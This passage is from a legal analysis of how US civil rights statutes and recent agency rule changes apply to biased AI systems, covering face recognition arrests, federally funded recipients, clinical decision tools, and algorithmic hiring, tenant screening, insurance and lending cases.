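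Even a complete victory for their argument would not do much for victims of unintended racial bias. If the vendor became a state actor, the Equal Protection Clause would apply to it on the same terms as to the agency, and a claimant would have to prove that the vendor chose its design because of the effect on her race. The proposal helps more with due process, where the vendor's secrecy and design choices may themselves be the problem. (Whether a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent is a separate question under the employment statutes.)

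### A casino's match and a police arrest

In Reno, Nevada, a private business ran the face recognition system and the police made the arrest. On 17 September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino stopped a guest, Jason Killinger, as he was leaving. The casino's system had matched him to a man banned for falling asleep on the property, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Richard Jager, a recently recruited police officer, arrested Killinger. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes a body camera recording in which Jager concedes that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger" but relies on the match, which the software scored at 100%.

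Killinger claims under the Fourth Amendment and Section 1983 that Jager arrested him without probable cause. Police can often rely on what a private business tells them, and Jager can argue that the casino's staff had also identified Killinger. But Jager knew that the identification came from software, and Killinger was in front of him denying it. Jager can also claim qualified immunity, since few courts had considered arrests of this kind by 2023.

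The city is liable only if its own policy or training caused the arrest. In 2026 a judge allowed Killinger to add Reno as a defendant, and Biometric Update reports that the city's police had no policy on face recognition. The suit alleges that poor training has led officers to make thousands of unlawful arrests. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) indicates that training is now the central issue for the city. Killinger has also asked for the names of 168 other people whom the casino's software allegedly identified. *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged by* (Conneller, 2026) describes this as a search for a wider pattern of wrongful arrests. The names alone would not prove a pattern, because some of the matches may have been correct and some may not have led to an arrest.

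The casino settled with Killinger before the city joined the case. A guest in his position can sue a casino under state law for wrongly detaining him or for using the software carelessly. A constitutional claim would be harder, because a business does not usually become a state actor by calling the police. It could become one if the police had agreed to arrest anyone the casino identified, without making their own assessment, because the two would then be acting jointly. The software maker could be sued under state law over a defective product, but a constitutional claim against it would be even harder because it had less to do with the arrest than the casino did.

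Killinger's case is not a discrimination claim, so he does not need to show that the software makes more mistakes about people of his race, or that the officer or the casino treated him worse because of his race. A Black guest arrested in the same circumstances would have the same Fourth Amendment claim, and evidence that the software's error rate varies by race could help her show that relying on it was unreasonable. To add an equal protection claim against the officer, she would have to prove that he acted because of her race.

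### The city building

In the running example, a guard at the entrance to the city building turns away a Black visitor after a false match. Showing a city policy is often the hardest part of a case against a city, but she can do it easily because the guard was following the city's rule to exclude anyone the software flags. Discriminatory intent is much harder to prove. The city can point to *Davis* if it did not know about the difference in error rates, and to *Feeney* if it knew and kept the system for security reasons. She would have a stronger claim if the city had installed the cameras only at buildings that mostly Black residents use and had recorded no security reason for the choice.

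Her other options depend on what happened at the door. If the guard merely refused to let her in, he probably did not seize her under the Fourth Amendment, but if he held her until the police came, the city would need to justify the detention. If she lost her benefits because she missed a hearing about them, she could argue that the city had denied her due process. She could make a similar argument if the city kept her on the watchlist and gave her no way to challenge the match, provided the ban cut her off from something she was legally entitled to. A visitor whose facial disfigurement caused the software to make an error could ask for a manual check under ADA Title II. Title VI may also apply if the department inside receives federal money.

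If the guard works for a private security company, he would probably still be a state actor because he is enforcing the city's rule at the city's door, but courts might not let him claim qualified immunity. The vendor has a stronger defense if it only supplied the software. If it also compiled the watchlist, chose the match threshold and told the city to exclude everyone above it, a claimant could compare it to the contractors in Michigan.

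## What changes when an organisation takes federal money?

A private organisation that takes federal money takes on duties it would not otherwise have. Title VI forbids recipients to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 protects disabled people, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health care on all these grounds, as well as sex and age. For decades, agencies' Title VI rules also forbade unintended racial discrimination, but many agencies have repealed that part since December 2025.

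### What counts as federal assistance

Grants are the clearest form of federal assistance, but the Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* also lists loans, donated property, land rented below the market price, staff lent by a federal agency and free training. A police department becomes a recipient by sending officers to the FBI Academy at no cost, and one that bought bulletproof vests with a federal grant remains a recipient for as long as it uses them. Title VI applies whatever the amount of assistance, even if it didn't fund the activity in dispute. It would therefore cover either department's use of face recognition, even if the city paid for the software.

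A procurement contract does not count as federal assistance, because the government is buying something at its market value, not helping the seller. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Army contracts did not make Xerox a recipient of assistance. A company that sells the Army face-matching cameras at the normal price therefore has no Title VI duties, but it would have them if it accepted a federal grant to improve the cameras. Broadcasting licences do not count as assistance either, and people do not become recipients by collecting Social Security payments.

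An organisation can also receive federal money indirectly. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a college was a recipient because its students paid their fees with federal grants. But benefiting from someone else's funding does not make an organisation a recipient. The Court held in 1986 that airlines were not recipients of federal airport grants, although they used the runways. In 1999 it held that collecting dues from federally funded colleges did not make the NCAA, the college sports body in *Hardie*, a recipient.

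### How much of the organisation Title VI covers

*Grove City* also held that the ban on discrimination applied only to the part of the college that received the money, its financial aid office. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, passed in 1988. The U.S. Code's *Federal authority and financial assistance to programs or activities* now defines what the ban covers, which depends on the type of organisation.

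If any part of a university or school system receives federal assistance, Title VI covers the whole institution. A Senate report on the 1987 Act mentioned campus restaurants, shuttle buses and bookshops, so a face-matching camera in a university bookshop is subject to Title VI even though one in an ordinary bookshop is not. In state and local government, the law covers the whole department that receives the money, but not usually the whole state or city. A grant to a city's housing office would not bring cameras run by its parks department under Title VI.

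If a private company's main business is education, health care, housing, social services, or parks and recreation, the law covers everything it does. The law also covers all of any other company that receives assistance "as a whole". Otherwise, it covers only the separate site that receives the money. If a supermarket chain took a grant to rebuild one warehouse, Title VI would apply at the warehouse but not in the shops.

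Under Title VI, agencies can act against an employer's staffing practices only if a primary objective of the funding is to provide jobs, and courts have generally applied the same limit to private suits. A nurse rejected by a funded hospital's recruiting software would normally have to use Title VII, the employment statute. Section 504 has no such limit, so a disabled nurse could rely on it.

### A vendor, a restaurant and a school

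Suppose a vendor sells diagnostic software to a hospital that receives federal funds. The hospital is a recipient, but the vendor is in much the same position as the NCAA, since some of its income comes from an organisation with federal funding. Buying the software does not relieve the hospital of its own duties, because agency rules forbid recipients to discriminate "through contractual or other arrangements".

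A vendor that takes over part of a hospital's work is more likely to be treated as a recipient of federal money. In *Frazier v. Board of Trustees* (1985), a disability case, the Fifth Circuit treated a contractor as a recipient because it performed core medical functions for which the hospital received federal money. In 2010, a Wisconsin judge declined to follow that decision, reasoning that the duties should apply only to organisations that can choose whether to take the money. Even under *Frazier*, a company that supplied a camera would probably not be a recipient, but one that ran a hospital's entire radiology department with AI might be.

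A restaurant loan counts as federal assistance under Title VI if a federal agency makes it directly, but not if a bank lends its own money and the government only guarantees repayment, because the statute excludes contracts of insurance or guaranty. The loan agreement may still contain its own promise not to discriminate. A direct loan to refit one branch would normally bring only that branch under Title VI. A customer there could already sue for race discrimination under Section 1981, but Title VI would also protect her from discrimination based on her country of birth.

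Tax exemption does not usually make a private school a recipient. A few courts have suggested otherwise, including one in 1972 that treated the tax deduction for charitable gifts as assistance. Most have disagreed, and in *Buettner-Hartsoe v. Baltimore Lutheran High School* (2024) the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had held that an exemption was enough. But a school that accepts surplus food from the Department of Agriculture is a recipient, and Title VI would apply to any software it used to score applicants.

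### *Alexander v. Sandoval*

Section 601 of the Civil Rights Act contains Title VI's ban on discrimination, and Section 602 requires agencies to issue rules to put it into effect. In December 1964 the federal health and education department wrote model rules forbidding recipients of federal money to use "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. The Justice Department adopted them in 1966, and other agencies followed. A scoring model or a face-matching threshold easily counts as one of these criteria or methods.

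In 2001 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that individuals cannot sue to enforce these rules. Martha Sandoval had sued Alabama's public safety department, which received federal funds, because the state offered driving tests only in English. She argued that the policy had a discriminatory effect based on national origin. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted that individuals can sue to enforce Section 601, but that section forbids only intentional discrimination. The agency rules forbade conduct that Section 601 allowed, so a private suit to enforce them needed separate permission from Congress, and Section 602 did not give it.

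The Court assumed, without deciding, that the rules were valid. As a result, a federal agency could still act against a funded university whose admissions software had an unjustified racial effect, but a rejected applicant could not sue over it. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, suggested that people might enforce the rules against public bodies through Section 1983, but appeals courts have mostly rejected that idea.

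### The Justice Department's repeal

On 10 December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the ban on discriminatory effects from its Title VI rules. It also removed references to effects from a provision on where recipients put their facilities, and provisions on affirmative action and employment. The change took effect the same day.

Section 602 lets agencies carry out the ban in Section 601. The department mainly argued that a rule forbidding what Section 601 permits goes well beyond that. It added that courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, since the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. It raised constitutional objections to disparate impact and cited Executive Order 14281, although it said it would have acted without the order. It also argued that recipients had to pay for studies of disparities they might not know about and then felt pressure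 to remove those disparities by taking account of race.

The statutory argument is strong after *Sandoval*, but the Supreme Court had never struck the rules down. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1983), five justices thought that agencies could make such rules, though they did not agree on a single opinion. The argument about costs is weaker. The department made about 21,600 awards, worth $19.6 billion, over four years, but had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. It did not know how many of these concerned only unintended effects, and it called its own enforcement of the effects rules "minimal and sporadic". Few recipients can have paid to defend such a case, though others may have paid for studies to avoid one.

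The law firm Dorsey (2025) described the repeal's immediate effect as "more academic than practical" because of *Sandoval*. NHeLP, a health law organisation, disagreed, arguing that people facing delayed treatment or unequal charges would lose protection that did not require proof of intent, leaving a "profound enforcement gap". Both arguments have merit, because the department rarely used the rules, but a federal investigation was the only remedy Title VI offered the victim of an unintentionally biased system.

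Recipients still have reasons to measure racial disparities. The department still requires them to have racial data available, and statistics can help prove intent under *Arlington Heights*. The law firm Pillsbury also saw a tension between the department's changes and July 2025 guidance from Attorney General Pam Bondi. The guidance recommended that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria and warned against using those criteria as deliberate proxies for race. A university that stopped monitoring the racial impact of its admissions software would find it harder to show that it was not using such proxies.

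The department made the change without inviting public comments, relying on an exemption in the Administrative Procedure Act for matters relating to grants, loans, benefits and contracts. Agencies had used this exemption for civil rights rules before, including in 2017 and 2020. No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to the repeal. A later administration could use the same exemption to bring the rules back quickly, but it would have to defend them in courts that no longer defer to its reading of the statute.

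### Other agencies' rules

The Department of Transportation (2026) made a similar change on 11 June 2026, again without taking public comment first. Suppose a city's bus company uses software to choose which routes to cut, and most of the cuts fall in Black neighbourhoods. Before the change, the department could have asked for a justification even if nobody had intended that result. The department considered keeping disparate impact for some highway and transit cases, but concluded that any version would conflict with the statute. It accepted that the repeal might leave some problems "unaddressed".

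Several other agencies changed their rules in the same year. The Department of Commerce (2026) published its rule on 16 April, and the Department of the Interior's took effect on 22 May. The Department of Labor followed on 2 July, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026). The Department of Education (2026) and the federal health department, HHS, followed in late July, and the National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities around the end of August. The director of HHS's civil rights office said it would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". In a statement published by the National Center for Youth Law (2026), civil rights groups called the Education Department's failure to invite comments "indefensible".

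Each agency's rules apply to the money it provides, so the older provisions remain wherever an agency has not repealed them. HUD's existing rules, for example, stay in force until HUD makes its proposal to remove them final. A rural hospital with funding from HHS and a loan from the Department of Agriculture would have to check both departments' rules. The older provisions currently give an injured person little help, because she cannot sue under them and the executive order directs agencies to give such cases low priority.

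### Disability and health care

The 2025 and 2026 repeals did not change Section 504, which uses the same broad definition of a covered organisation as Title VI. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), disabled patients challenged Tennessee's decision to cut annual hospital cover under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, from 20 days to 14. About 27% of disabled patients needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of others. The Supreme Court assumed that Section 504 covers some unintended effects, but ruled for Tennessee because disabled patients still had "meaningful access" to the same 14 days.

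A state could therefore use software that applied one neutral limit to everyone's care, even if disabled people needed more. Its legal position would be weaker if the software rejected people who could not complete a voice interview and the state offered no other way to apply. Those applicants would have lost all access, and recipients of federal money must make reasonable modifications to their procedures.

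Section 1557 applies to health programmes that receive federal assistance. Unlike Title VI, it expressly includes contracts of insurance. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), HHS's 2024 rule covers any provider that receives payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the current text of the rule, covers all the operations of hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. If a pharmacy takes Medicare payments, Section 1557 therefore applies to how it uses security cameras on customers, even though Title II usually does not cover shops like Rite Aid's.

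A claim under Section 1557 may still require proof of intent. Most courts apply the test from the older statute that covers the trait, so a claim about race requires intent, as under Title VI. A claim about disability often does not, though the Sixth Circuit requires it there too. HHS's July 2026 change also affects Section 1557 indirectly. The Section 1557 rule requires recipients to follow the specific bans in HHS's Title VI rules, and HHS has deleted the ban on discriminatory effects from those rules.

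### Tools that support clinical decisions

One provision of the Section 1557 rule, 45 C.F.R. 92.210, applies directly to medical AI. It covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. The examples in Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* range from paper flowcharts to risk assessments and software in medical devices.

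Providers must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with an input that measures race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it. These last two duties have applied since May 2025. HHS explains in a letter on AI that the rule does not prescribe particular steps, which gives small clinics flexibility but leaves them unsure how much checking is enough.

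The duty to identify tools does not cover AI that uses only proxies for protected traits. Suppose a hospital uses software to predict from past spending which patients' care will cost most, and offers those patients extra nursing support. If Black patients have received less care than equally ill white patients, the software will underestimate how ill they are. If the software uses none of the six protected traits as an input, the hospital has no specific duty to identify it or reduce the risk, even though past spending acts as a proxy for race. If the software also uses age, as many medical tools do, both duties apply. The general ban applies in either case, but it does not require the hospital to look for the problem.

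The provision remained in the federal code in mid-July 2026. In October 2025, a Mississippi court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remained in force. The July repeal concerned the Title VI rules. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that HHS's intentions were unclear because it had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising.

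### Losing funds and paying damages

An agency that finds discrimination must first try to get the recipient to comply voluntarily. If that fails, it can begin to withdraw the money or ask the Justice Department to sue. Withdrawal requires a hearing, a formal finding and a report to Congress, then a thirty-day wait. It is also limited to the programme in which the agency found discrimination, although the duty not to discriminate covers much more of the organisation. Cutting off a hospital's Medicare payments would hurt its patients, including those the law is meant to protect, so agencies have good reason to settle.

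Individuals can sue for an injunction and for compensation if the discrimination was intentional. The Supreme Court has limited what they can recover by comparing federal funding to a contract. A recipient agrees to conditions in exchange for money, so it should face only the kinds of liability it could have expected when it accepted.

Police in Kansas City arrested Jeffrey Gorman, who used a wheelchair, and took him to the station in a van that was not equipped for wheelchairs. They strapped him to a bench, but the straps came loose and he was seriously injured. A jury awarded him about $1 million in compensation and $1.2 million in punitive damages. In *Barnes v. Gorman* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected the punitive damages under Section 504 and ADA Title II, because courts do not normally award them for breach of contract. Both statutes borrow their remedies from Title VI, so the same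 limit applies to Title VI.

In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), Jane Cummings, a deaf and legally blind woman, sued a Texas physiotherapy provider under Section 504 and Section 1557 after it refused her request for a sign language interpreter and suggested written notes, lip-reading or gestures instead. The Court held by six votes to three that she could not recover damages for emotional distress, which are also unusual in contract cases. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that courts do allow such damages when a contract is mainly about something other than money and a breach is likely to cause distress, and argued that a promise not to discriminate is that kind of contract.

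*Cummings* greatly reduces the value of many claims about AI. If a funded clinic's software wrongly turns someone away, that person may lose only a bus fare. The main harm is humiliation, and these statutes now provide no damages for it. A claimant who can prove intentional race discrimination in a contract will therefore usually want to add a claim under Section 1981, which allows damages for distress.

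### The hospital door

The hospital in the running example takes Medicare payments, so Title VI and Section 1557 apply at its entrance as well as on its wards. If the software falsely matches a Black woman visiting her brother and the guard sends her away, Section 1981 would probably not help her because she was not trying to buy anything. Title VI does not require a purchase, but she would have to prove that the hospital intended to discriminate. Courts give Title VI's ban on discrimination the same meaning as the Equal Protection Clause, so the hospital has the same defences as the city.

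Before July 2026 she could have complained to HHS about the error rates alone, and HHS could have asked the hospital to justify the system or have guards check the photographs. HHS will still consider the error rates, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule on clinical tools does not help her either, because the camera at the door is used for a security decision. The rule might apply if the emergency department used the same software to flag patients as violent and doctors relied on the flags when choosing treatment.

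The woman would have a stronger claim if she had come for emergency treatment, because a separate federal law would require the emergency department to examine her, whatever the reason for the match. A man whose facial scarring confused the software would also have a stronger claim, because he could ask for a manual check under Section 504, as he could at the city building under ADA Title II.

The restaurant's customer can seek damages for her humiliation under Section 1981. The hospital visitor can claim damages under Title VI, but probably only for small expenses such as her fare. She does not have to notify a state authority before suing, and she can complain to HHS without a lawyer. The customer is now slightly better off if her claim is about unintended effects, because some courts may still accept such a claim under Title II. The visitor could try the same argument if the hospital has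 a café open to the public.

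## How does the law treat AI in hiring, housing and lending?

Employers, landlords and lenders generally face wider liability for a biased AI system than restaurants do. Title II applies only to listed types of business and Title VI only to organisations that take federal money, but the statutes on work, housing and credit apply to nearly everyone who carries out a covered activity, such as hiring someone or letting a flat. Claimants also often don't have to prove that the discrimination was intentional. The Supreme Court has held that the employment and housing statutes forbid some unintentional discrimination, and federal regulators took the same view of the credit statute for almost fifty years.

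The Court's rulings depend heavily on each statute's wording. Title VII forbids employers to classify staff in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status because of race or another protected trait. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of such a trait. Both phrases describe a result, which software can produce without anyone intending it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" but has no similar phrase about results, and regulators and consumer groups now disagree about whether it covers unintended effects.

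### Employers under Title VII

Title VII applies to employers that have at least 15 employees in 20 or more weeks of the current or previous year. A café with eight employees could use a CV-screening tool that favours men without violating Title VII, though many state laws cover smaller employers.

In 1972 Congress extended Title VII to state and local governments and to most federal jobs. The Black applicants in *Washington v. Davis* had sued over a police hiring test before then, so the Supreme Court decided their case under the Constitution, which requires proof of intent to discriminate. If a police force used the same test today, or software that scored video interviews with similar results, rejected applicants could sue under Title VII without proving intent, and the force would have to justify its choice. Job applicants can therefore have more legal protection against a city than visitors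 to its buildings do.

### *Griggs* and the 1991 Act

Before Title VII took effect in 1965, the Duke Power Company let Black employees at one of its North Carolina power stations work only in the labour department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. The company then opened the other departments, but a labourer who wanted to transfer needed a high school diploma or passing scores on two general aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined the better-paid departments before the company required them were doing their jobs well.

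In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer could not use a requirement that disproportionately excluded Black workers unless it could show that the requirement was related to the job. This applied even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind Duke Power's requirements. A CV-screening model can cause the same problem if it learns to favor graduates of certain colleges because past recruits came from them, when other people could do the work equally well.

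In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argues that the *Griggs* Court barely analysed Title VII's text and mainly deferred to the EEOC. This criticism carries less weight in employment cases, because Congress approved the disparate-impact doctrine in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after the Supreme Court had made such claims harder to win in 1989. Under the Act, once a worker shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the worker can win if the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

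Under the 1991 Act, a worker normally has to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity, but she can challenge a whole decision process if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of inputs may well be such a process. The Act also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. So an employer that finds that its software underrates Black applicants probably cannot just add points to their scores. It would have to change what the software measures or stop using it.

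A worker who proves only disparate impact can win a job, back pay and an order to change the practice, but not damages for distress or punitive damages, which require proof of intent. Before suing, she must file a charge with the EEOC. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close charges that alleged only disparate impact, so she will probably have to bring the lawsuit herself. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion does not prevent her from doing so.

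### Age and disability at work

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over and covers private employers with at least 20 staff. It also allows disparate impact claims, but employers have an easier defence. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), Jackson, Mississippi, had given proportionally larger pay rises to police officers with less than five years' service, most of whom were younger. The Supreme Court ruled that older officers could sue over unintended effects, but the city won because it had a reasonable motive other than age, which was to match what nearby forces paid recruits. It did not have to show that no fairer method existed.

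Older applicants rejected by the software may have no such claim. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the relevant provision protects only existing employees, because it refers to a person's "status as an employee". However, a federal judge in California has let older applicants pursue an impact claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a vendor of screening software.

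Disabled applicants have stronger protection. Title I of the ADA, which covers employers with 15 or more staff, forbids selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability" unless the criteria are job related and necessary. An applicant can bring a claim without statistics about other disabled people. Employers must also make reasonable adjustments to their hiring process.

In March 2025 the ACLU's Colorado branch filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning during an automated video interview run by HireVue, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue denied that Intuit had used its AI-based assessment. The case may not depend on whether Intuit used AI, because refusing a reasonable request for captions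 can be unlawful even if a person scores the interview.

### The Fair Housing Act and the need for a cause

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers sales, rentals, mortgages and services connected with a home. It applies however few tenants or staff a business has, though it exempts some small landlords, such as an owner who lives in a building with no more than four flats. A person who suffers discrimination can go straight to court within two years. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, they can win compensation, punitive damages, an injunction and legal fees.

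*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned tax credits for developers of low-income housing. A Dallas non-profit that helped poor families find homes showed that about 92% of the city's tax-credit flats were in areas where white people were a minority. The non-profit argued that Texas was reinforcing segregation by approving too many projects in those areas and too few in white suburbs.

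The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Act by five votes to four, but Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion limited them. A claimant who shows a statistical disparity must also identify a policy of the defendant that causes it, which the Court called a "robust causality requirement". Kennedy feared that landlords and developers would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. When the case returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

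If an apartment building has few Black tenants, that alone does not show that the owner's screening software broke the law, since few Black people may have applied. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that the software rejects anyone a landlord has ever filed to evict, even if the tenant won, and that this rule disproportionately excludes Black applicants. Software can make it easier to prove that a rule caused the disparity, because it applies a definite rule to every applicant, but only if the plaintiff can find out what the rule is.

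### A tenant's SafeRent score

In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher that would pay much of her rent. The management company rejected her after the screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324, below the required 443. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but the management company said it could not override the result.

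Louis and another Black voucher holder sued in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*. They alleged that the score depended on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but not on the voucher, even though vouchers covered more than 70% of a typical holder's rent. Black and Hispanic applicants tend to have lower credit scores, so leaving out the voucher would hurt them more. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the main housing discrimination claims continue, finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly connected the scoring method to the racial disparity. At that stage, she also rejected SafeRent's argument that the Act did not apply to a company that only supplied scores.

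SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million while maintaining that its scores were lawful, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with housing vouchers unless an independent expert has validated it. The settlement sets no legal precedent, but it changed the product for voucher holders across the country.

### Insurance claims at State Farm

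*Huskey v. State Farm* concerns home insurance. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, filed a claim with State Farm for storm damage in 2021. She and another policyholder allege that the company's fraud-detection algorithms flag Black customers' claims for extra checks more often than white customers'. They cite a survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders in the Midwest, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to have had to submit extra paperwork.

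State Farm asked the court to dismiss the suit. In September 2023, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the claims under two parts of the Fair Housing Act but let a claim proceed under a third, which forbids discrimination in services connected with a home. She found it plausible that the algorithms had caused the difference, based on the survey and on research into how fraud-detection models can acquire bias.

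The evidence of causation is weaker than in *SafeRent*. Louis knew her score and the cut-off, whereas Huskey has to infer from delays and requests for documents that software treated her differently. Decisions by human claims handlers could also explain the survey results. Pallmeyer's decision allows the plaintiffs to seek State Farm's records, but they must still prove that the software caused the difference in treatment.

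### HUD's rule on unintended effects

HUD's current rule, 24 C.F.R. 100.500, applies the usual three-step test for disparate impact to housing. It also covers a practice that has not yet caused a disparity but predictably will. The defendant must show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest.

HUD first issued its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule in 2013. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, it adopted a version more favourable to defendants, with a new defence for some tools that predict outcomes, such as whether a tenant will default. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. An insurers' association challenged the restored rule, lost in the trial court and appealed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact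 rule* (2026).

In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting the rule, arguing that it presumes discrimination whenever outcomes differ between groups. That is an exaggeration, since a claimant has to prove that the practice caused the difference, and the defendant can justify the practice. In August HUD reopened the comment period until 9 October, but only for a related change to its Title VI rules. It does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so the 2023 rule remains in force.

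HUD says the deletion would not "affect any rights or obligations". The right to sue would largely remain, because it comes from the Act as the Supreme Court has interpreted it. But tenants would lose a settled statement of who has to prove what, and courts in different regions could apply different tests. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that this would make claims more complex. The National Association of Realtors (2026) also opposed the deletion, calling disparate impact liability settled law that it wanted to keep using against discriminatory policies of local governments.

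Tenants have already lost some help from HUD. The National Apartment Association reported that the department decided in September 2025 to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. A tenant with evidence like Louis's can still sue without complaining to HUD first, but she may have to pay for the statistical analysis herself.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers mortgages, credit cards, car loans and business loans. Congress passed it in 1974 to ban discrimination based on sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. A borrower can sue for compensation and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

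The Act also requires lenders to explain refusals, which employers and landlords generally do not have to do under the discrimination statutes. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, the lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. A lender that uses an AI model therefore has to know which factors counted most against her. The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not change this duty.

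These explanations are limited as evidence of discrimination. A borrower who learns that her college counted against her can question that criterion, but the notice contains no information about how other applicants fared. To show that the criterion harmed one group more than another, she would need data on many loans, which government investigators can obtain more easily than she can.

### The Earnest settlement

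In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its AI underwriting model for disparate impact. The model used the loan default rate at the applicant's college. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, so the model allegedly put them at a disadvantage even if their own finances were sound.

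Another rule automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents. The office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on inconsistent human decisions and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. It relied on the state's consumer protection law and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The settlement required Earnest to stop using these criteria, test its models and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations.

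When Earnest settled, Regulation B still recognised disparate impact. The federal claim about college default rates would be harder to bring now, but the state law has not changed.

### The CFPB's change to Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", modelled on *Griggs*, to apply to credit. The CFPB's April 2026 rule, in force since 21 July, replaced that statement with one saying that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. According to the new official commentary, neutral criteria break the law only if they act as proxies for a protected trait and someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. If a model is trained on data in which postcodes predict default, and nobody chose postcodes to exclude Black borrowers, the lender has not broken the Act as the CFPB now reads it.

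The bureau mainly argues that, unlike Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, the Act has no language about results. It also notes that the old rule relied solely on congressional committee reports. But the 1976 Senate report is unusually direct. It states that courts and agencies could consider "the effects of a creditor's practices" and cites *Griggs* as a guide.

*Inclusive Communities* is a bigger problem for the CFPB. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages allows disparate impact claims, even though that section, like the credit statute, only forbids lenders to "discriminate". The bureau replies that other parts of the housing statute supported such claims. For example, the statute protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, a protection they would not need if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The bureau finds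 nothing similar in the credit statute, but its opponents point to a provision there that makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau answers that this could refer to degrees of intent.

Both readings are plausible, and the Supreme Court has never chosen between them. The bureau counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the Act allows disparate impact claims and two that have assumed it does. It dismisses the two findings because the courts did not analyse the Act's text.

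Fair housing groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, brought the pending Washington suit against the new rule in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027. The publication expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in Boston on 29 October.

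### What borrowers can still do

The change hurts homebuyers least because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. Homebuyers can still challenge a lender's model for unintended discriminatory effects under *Inclusive Communities*.

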